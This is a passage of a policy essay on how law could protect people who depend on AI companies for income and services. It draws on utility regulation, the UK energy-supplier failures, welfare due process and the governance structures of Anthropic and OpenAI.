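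Marciniak notes that several competing models can also depend on the same cloud company, chip maker or distribution platform. If the cloud company banned some use of AI, customers who switched assistants could face the same ban. Switching also wouldn't help if a government required every provider to report certain conversations.

The most serious case is a customer no provider wants. A household that costs its provider 1,000 a month and pays nothing could have portable records, no penalties for leaving and a free choice of assistant, and still find no other firm willing to take it on.

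## What would restrain an AI provider that people cannot leave?

If no other provider will take a household, it needs rights against its current one. Such rights cost money and can slow a company down, so they should apply only where people really depend on the provider. Marciniak argues that the danger is greatest when four conditions coincide: the service matters to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. An AI firm that paid people's income could meet all four conditions, while a photo-editing app would not meet the first.

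### Losing support without warning

Many coal companies could evict a family with five days' notice. Under a duty to serve, an AI provider would have to accept everyone who met its published terms, and could drop a person only for listed reasons. English common law imposed a similar duty on innkeepers and carriers, and American states later applied it to railways, gas and electricity.

People must be able to enforce the duty before they run out of money. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because someone who loses them by mistake may have nothing to live on while waiting for a decision. The ruling binds only governments, so people supported by an AI firm would need a new law entitling them to notice, written reasons and an appeal to someone the firm does not employ.

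Suppose a firm pays a household 2,000 a month and threatens to stop because one member has criticised it in public. If the firm can act at once, the household could lose all of it. If payments continue during an appeal, and the appeal body would uphold one in twenty such decisions, the expected loss falls to 100 a month, which many people would risk to say what they think.

The same rule would benefit people who had no right to the money. If 10,000 people claimed fraudulently and each appeal took three months, the firm would pay out 60 million that it might never recover. An AI firm may also have good reason to act immediately, for example against someone who is using its model to break into hospital computers. The law could let it suspend the dangerous function at once while the person's income and medical advice continued, so that one breach would not cut off everything the firm provides.

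Japan's rule against unfair dismissal made firms choosier about whom they hired, and some pressured unwanted staff to resign. A duty to serve would prevent an AI provider from being choosy in this way, because the duty covers accepting people as well as keeping them. But the provider could still drive out people who are expensive to serve by giving them slow or careless service, so the law would also need a minimum standard of quality. That standard is much harder to define for an AI tutor than for an electricity supply.

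Some of the people an AI provider affects would never have been its customers. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes rights to be notified, contest decisions and obtain redress when cities use AI in planning public space. Similar rights could protect someone whose benefits depended on software that a government had bought.

### Conditions on how people live

Coal companies made miners promise not to join a union, and Chilean landlords told their workers how to vote. A law could ban any condition that the provider does not need in order to deliver the service safely. A medical service could then require patients to report their symptoms honestly, but it could not forbid them to join a campaign against the firm.

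Some cases would be hard to judge. A provider might pay people more if they exercised, and say that this reduced its medical costs. It might also forbid users to produce fake election news with its model. That rule would probably be acceptable because it concerns misuse of the service, but a rule against criticising the firm on another company's website would not.

A provider could still punish people for their opinions and give a different reason. Chile's secret ballot avoided this problem by hiding people's votes from landlords. An AI firm could similarly bar the staff and software that decide on payments from seeing users' conversations. This separation would make fraud harder to detect, and a financial adviser without information about a user's other dealings with the firm might give worse advice.

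Keeping a provider politically neutral would take further rules, because it can influence people without threatening them. It might add a line to every payment notice warning that a proposed tax would reduce the next payment, or adjust what its assistant tells people about the tax. Among 50 million dependent voters, swaying only 1 percent would change 500,000 votes. A law could ban campaigning in payment notices, and outside testers could check the assistant for slant by asking it the same political questions from many different accounts.

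A rule against slanted AI output would require someone to decide what counts as slanted, and a ruling party could use that power to suppress accurate criticism of itself. In the United States, the First Amendment would also limit what the government could demand. Rules against tying payments to political conduct are safer, because a court can decide whether a firm cut someone off for their politics without deciding whose politics are right. Users should be able to bring those cases themselves, since the government may benefit from the firm's pressure, as in Russia.

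### Harm that the provider hides

Chisso kept its cat experiment secret while the city defended the company's plant. An AI firm might likewise say nothing if it found that its AI medical adviser often missed a disease in one group of patients. Outside inspectors would need to see internal test results, because the published record would not show the problem. They would also need the right to publish without a minister's approval. In Minamata, the health ministry's subcommittee had to disband just as its findings became inconvenient.

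Existing disclosure rules mainly serve investors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, as saying it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little about it. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the law professor Stavros Gadinis expects Anthropic's stock-market listing to bring out much more information. It probably will, but investors mostly ask about what affects profits and may take little interest in harm to people who bring in no revenue.

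Inspectors can miss things that employees such as Chisso's hospital director know. A ban on dismissing people who report harm would help, but other firms in the industry might still refuse to hire them. American securities law addresses this by paying informants 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. Britain's Truck Acts offered informers far too little.

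The law should also cancel any settlement in which a firm concealed what it knew. Minamata's patients had to wait until 1973 for a court to cancel theirs.

Inspection and public disclosure both carry risks. An inspector who holds the details of a powerful model is a target for thieves. Inspectors may also need to learn the technology from the firms they inspect, and may hope to work for them later. An employee who publishes a safety flaw may help someone exploit it, so employees could report flaws to the inspector first and go public only if the inspector did nothing.

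### When the provider fails

The people of Pikalyovo got help in 2009 because a prime minister chose to intervene. Britain, by contrast, has standing rules for when energy suppliers fail, and it needed them when wholesale gas prices rose nearly sixfold between February and December 2021.

When a small energy supplier fails, the regulator, Ofgem, can appoint a "supplier of last resort", which takes over the customers immediately so that nobody loses heating. It later recovers its extra costs through everyone's bills. About 2.4 million customers had moved this way by June 2022, according to official figures reproduced by the Fresh Produce Consortium (2022). *The energy supplier market*, a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, put the cost of 28 failures at £2.7 billion. That is roughly £1,100 for each customer who moved, though it includes payments towards renewable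 energy that the failed firms had missed. Citizens Advice's *Market Meltdown* estimated that these customers' bills rose by an average of £30 a month. Some also faced billing delays or lost protections on their debts.

Bulb Energy had about 1.6 million customers, far more than most of the failed suppliers. In November 2021 it became the first supplier to enter special administration, in which a court appoints an administrator to keep customers supplied while the government lends the money. A year later the government agreed to sell the business to a rival, Octopus Energy.

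The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* reports that in November 2022 official forecasters expected the rescue to have a gross cost of £6.5 billion, and that the administrators later reduced this to £3.02 billion, mainly because energy prices had fallen. Octopus then repaid the government. A letter from the energy department, quoted in Not Ltd's *Octopus Energy to Repay £3bn Taxpayer Support for Bulb Rescue*, put the net cost at about £6.1 million, with the final figure due in 2025. Octopus Energy claims that the government made a profit of £1.5 billion, but this leaves out a similar amount the government spent on the administration. The low cost was partly luck, because the government had taken the risk that energy prices would rise further.

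If a provider failed, an AI service would be harder to keep running than a gas supply. Gas is the same whoever sells it, but an AI tutor depends on a particular model and on computers that the failed firm may rent. Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). An administrator would need the legal right to keep using both the model and the computers while looking for a buyer, and the government might have to pay the rent.

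A buyer might take over paying customers, as Octopus did, but nobody would buy a duty to support people who pay nothing, so the firm would need a reserve to keep supporting them if it failed. If it paid 10 million people 1,000 a month, a six-month reserve would be 60 billion. If that money earned 4 percentage points less in safe assets than in the business, the reserve would cost the firm 2.4 billion a year. That is 20 a month for each recipient, or only 2 percent of the payment. The firm could not keep the reserve in its own shares or those of other AI companies, because they might collapse just when people needed the money. Even then, six months of payments would only give the state time to take over.

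Rules like these have to start before a firm is in trouble. The National Audit Office found that Ofgem's approach to licensing and monitoring had made failures more likely and more expensive. But Utility Week's *Ofgem supplier clampdown ‘risks hindering net zero efforts’* reports the watchdog's warning that stricter rules could reduce competition and raise bills. Rescues can also reduce competition. Taking on Bulb's customers made Octopus the country's largest electricity supplier, according to City AM's *Octopus to repay £3bn of Bulb nationalisation costs after supplier’s collapse*.

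### Regulators, governments and users in charge

A firm could obey all these rules and still decide alone what to build, what to charge and how much to pay people. The Pullman Company refused even to discuss wages and rents, and its tenants had no way to overrule it.

Public-utility regulation leaves a company in private hands but limits its prices. In the traditional American method, the regulator sets

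allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (rate of return × capital invested)

If a provider has invested 100 billion, and the regulator allows a 7 percent return plus 20 billion for running costs and 20 billion for depreciation, it can collect 47 billion a year, or 940 from each of 50 million customers. A well-known flaw of this method is that it rewards unnecessary investment. A firm that can raise money at 5 percent gains 2 a year on every extra 100 it invests, so it has a reason to build data centres that nobody needs. AI costs also change so fast that a price based on last year's accounts could soon be far too high. A price limit doesn't help people who pay no bill, so the law would have to set the payments they receive separately.

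Under public ownership, the government would appoint the managers, and voters could remove the government. This would give everyone some say, including people who do not use the service. But an election decides many issues at once, so someone who wants a better AI doctor may still vote for the current government because they support its foreign policy.

Users could also run the provider themselves. In the 1930s, American farmers whom private power companies had not connected used federal loans to set up electric cooperatives. Customers own the cooperative and elect its board, so they can replace the people who run it even though they cannot switch to another network. However, few customers usually vote, so managers may face little pressure.

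A weaker version would reserve some seats on an AI firm's board for users. Their representatives would see the firm's plans and could object, but the other directors could outvote them. A global firm would also have to decide whether a person who relied on it for income should have the same vote as a customer who used it to write emails. User seats would not protect outsiders either. Users might side with the firm against people living beside its power stations, as Minamata's unions and assembly sided with Chisso.

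### Receiving income or controlling the asset

Another possibility is to make people owners. Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give people over the capital that produces it:

| Arrangement | How recipients could influence the firm |
|---|---|
| Gifts from the owners | Not at all |
| Basic income from taxes | By electing governments that tax and regulate firms operating in the country |
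| State wealth fund | Through the government's votes as a shareholder, wherever the firm operates |
| Personal shares | Through their own votes, if the shares carry them |

The difference matters most if the firm moves abroad or the government stops paying. A tax may no longer reach a firm that has left, but its shareholders are still entitled to dividends. People who hold shares directly do not need the state to pass the dividends on. A state fund, however, can vote as one large shareholder, while millions of small ones would struggle to act together.

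Trammell and Ho also ask why a government should hand out shares when it could pay cash and let people buy them. One reason is that some people would save too little. Another is that widespread ownership might protect everyone, including those who own nothing, from a few very rich people with armies of machines. These are reasonable arguments for limiting sales of the shares. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992 and allowed them to be sold. Many people sold theirs cheaply, which helped managers and financiers gain control of the companies.

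Owning shares may bring little control. *The governance of dual class firms* (2026) reports that Elon Musk is entitled to about 42 percent of the income of the rocket company SpaceX but holds more than 80 percent of the votes. Other investors are entitled to more than half of the income but cannot outvote him. A fund like the one OpenAI has proposed could leave citizens in the same position unless its shares carried substantial voting power.

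### Whom Anthropic and OpenAI answer to

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which must balance their shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Both also let people other than ordinary investors choose directors.

At Anthropic, that power belongs partly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees do not profit from the share it holds. Its four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and one seat is empty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the trust elects a majority of the board. But according to Ortutay, the trust directly elects only three of the seven directors, and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent to that person's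 appointment or removal.

The founders also dominate the shareholder vote. A company the seven of them own holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything, and it keeps that power until the number of founders in the company has stayed below three for 90 days. The founders could give away nearly all their wealth without losing this power. If the government bought every voting share on the market and divided them among its citizens, the founders could still outvote them all. Their share would follow the public's vote only if the founders could not reach a majority among themselves.

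OpenAI separates income from control in a different way. When the company restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owned 26 percent of it, but the foundation appoints all the directors through a special class of share. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board.

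The foundation also has stronger powers over safety than Anthropic's trust appears to have. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI confirms that the foundation's safety committee can block a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. The company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. OpenAI must report publicly each year on its mission, and the foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

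The people who hold these powers may be reluctant to use them. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board after the restructuring, and one more was due to leave the company's board within a year. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

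OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. An independent review later attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to fears about safety. Altman returned within days, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The employees and investors could overrule the board because the company would have lost a great deal without them. People who brought the firm no money would not have that leverage.

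Only three companies have ever given such guardians power to override investors, according to a Harvard paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter that Fortune (2026) describes. They are OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where the arrangement failed badly. Three cases are too few to prove that the idea cannot work.

Even if both structures worked as intended, neither would make the firm accountable to the people who depend on it. Users do not choose Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation's directors. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to a person merely because the company's conduct affects them, and only shareholders can sue to enforce its public purpose. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, but the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes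 review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity", which gives a household that has lost its income no special claim.

Their safeguards are also aimed at unsafe models, and a committee that can stop one cannot necessarily stop a price rise or restore someone's account. The companies also decide largely for themselves how much to give away. Anthropic has put about 5 percent of its shares, without votes, into a fund for public benefit. The OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The grants equaled about 0.025 percent of the holdings' value. The foundation could not easily have spent shares in a private company, so its grants may grow, but nobody outside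 it has a right to them.

### What strong rules could break

Companies often gain influence over their regulators, because a rule may be worth billions to a firm and only a few dollars to each customer. West Virginia's coal lobbyists wrote the law meant to control scrip. The board that regulated American airlines let no new company onto the main interstate routes from 1938 to 1978. If AI providers needed a licence, today's leading firms might use that requirement to keep out rivals who would treat people better. Rights that users can enforce in court are less vulnerable, since a firm would have to influence many judges instead of one agency.

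Rules could also slow improvements that dependent people need. If a firm had to keep every old model running for a year, it would have less computing power for new ones. A price limit could discourage investment in a cheaper and better medical service. But this objection is much weaker against rules that require appeals or inspection, or that ban political conditions, because they restrict how a firm treats people and leave it fairly free to invent things.

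The hardest objection to answer is that the state could be a worse provider than any company. Soviet workers could escape a bad manager but not the state. A government that paid everyone's income and ran their AI doctor could learn more about its critics than Soviet officials knew, and it would also control the police.

This is a good reason not to replace several private providers with a single public one. A government can pay people without running the services they buy. If the law fixes the amount and the government pays it in money, officials have little discretion over who gets what, and people can choose their own doctor or tutor. Courts must also be willing to rule against the government. Dividing duties will not protect people in a country where one party controls all the institutions. A choice of private providers might be safer there, provided the party does not control those too.

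### Rules to make before people depend on the firms

People have the best chance of winning these protections while AI firms still need workers, paying customers and permission to build. Rights to income and control should come early, because owners are unlikely to grant them later. OpenAI once limited what its investors could earn and promised the rest to its nonprofit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the 2025 restructuring removed the limits. Nobody was living on that money yet, but the change shows why a company's promise is a poor substitute for a law. Anthropic's founders secured their 50.1 percent of the votes before the public could buy shares, and several parties would now have to agree to change the arrangement.

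Inspection and protection for informants should also start now. They cost little compared with the harm they could reveal, and once a government relies on a firm for much of its revenue, it may not want to know what inspectors would find. Reserves take years of profits to build, so a firm should start building them before it takes on people who cannot support themselves. Appeals and limits on conditions can wait longer, but they should be in force before the firm makes its first payment.

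Price regulation can wait longer because most people can still switch between AI services. A regulator that set prices today might also protect the current leaders from competitors who would otherwise bring prices down.
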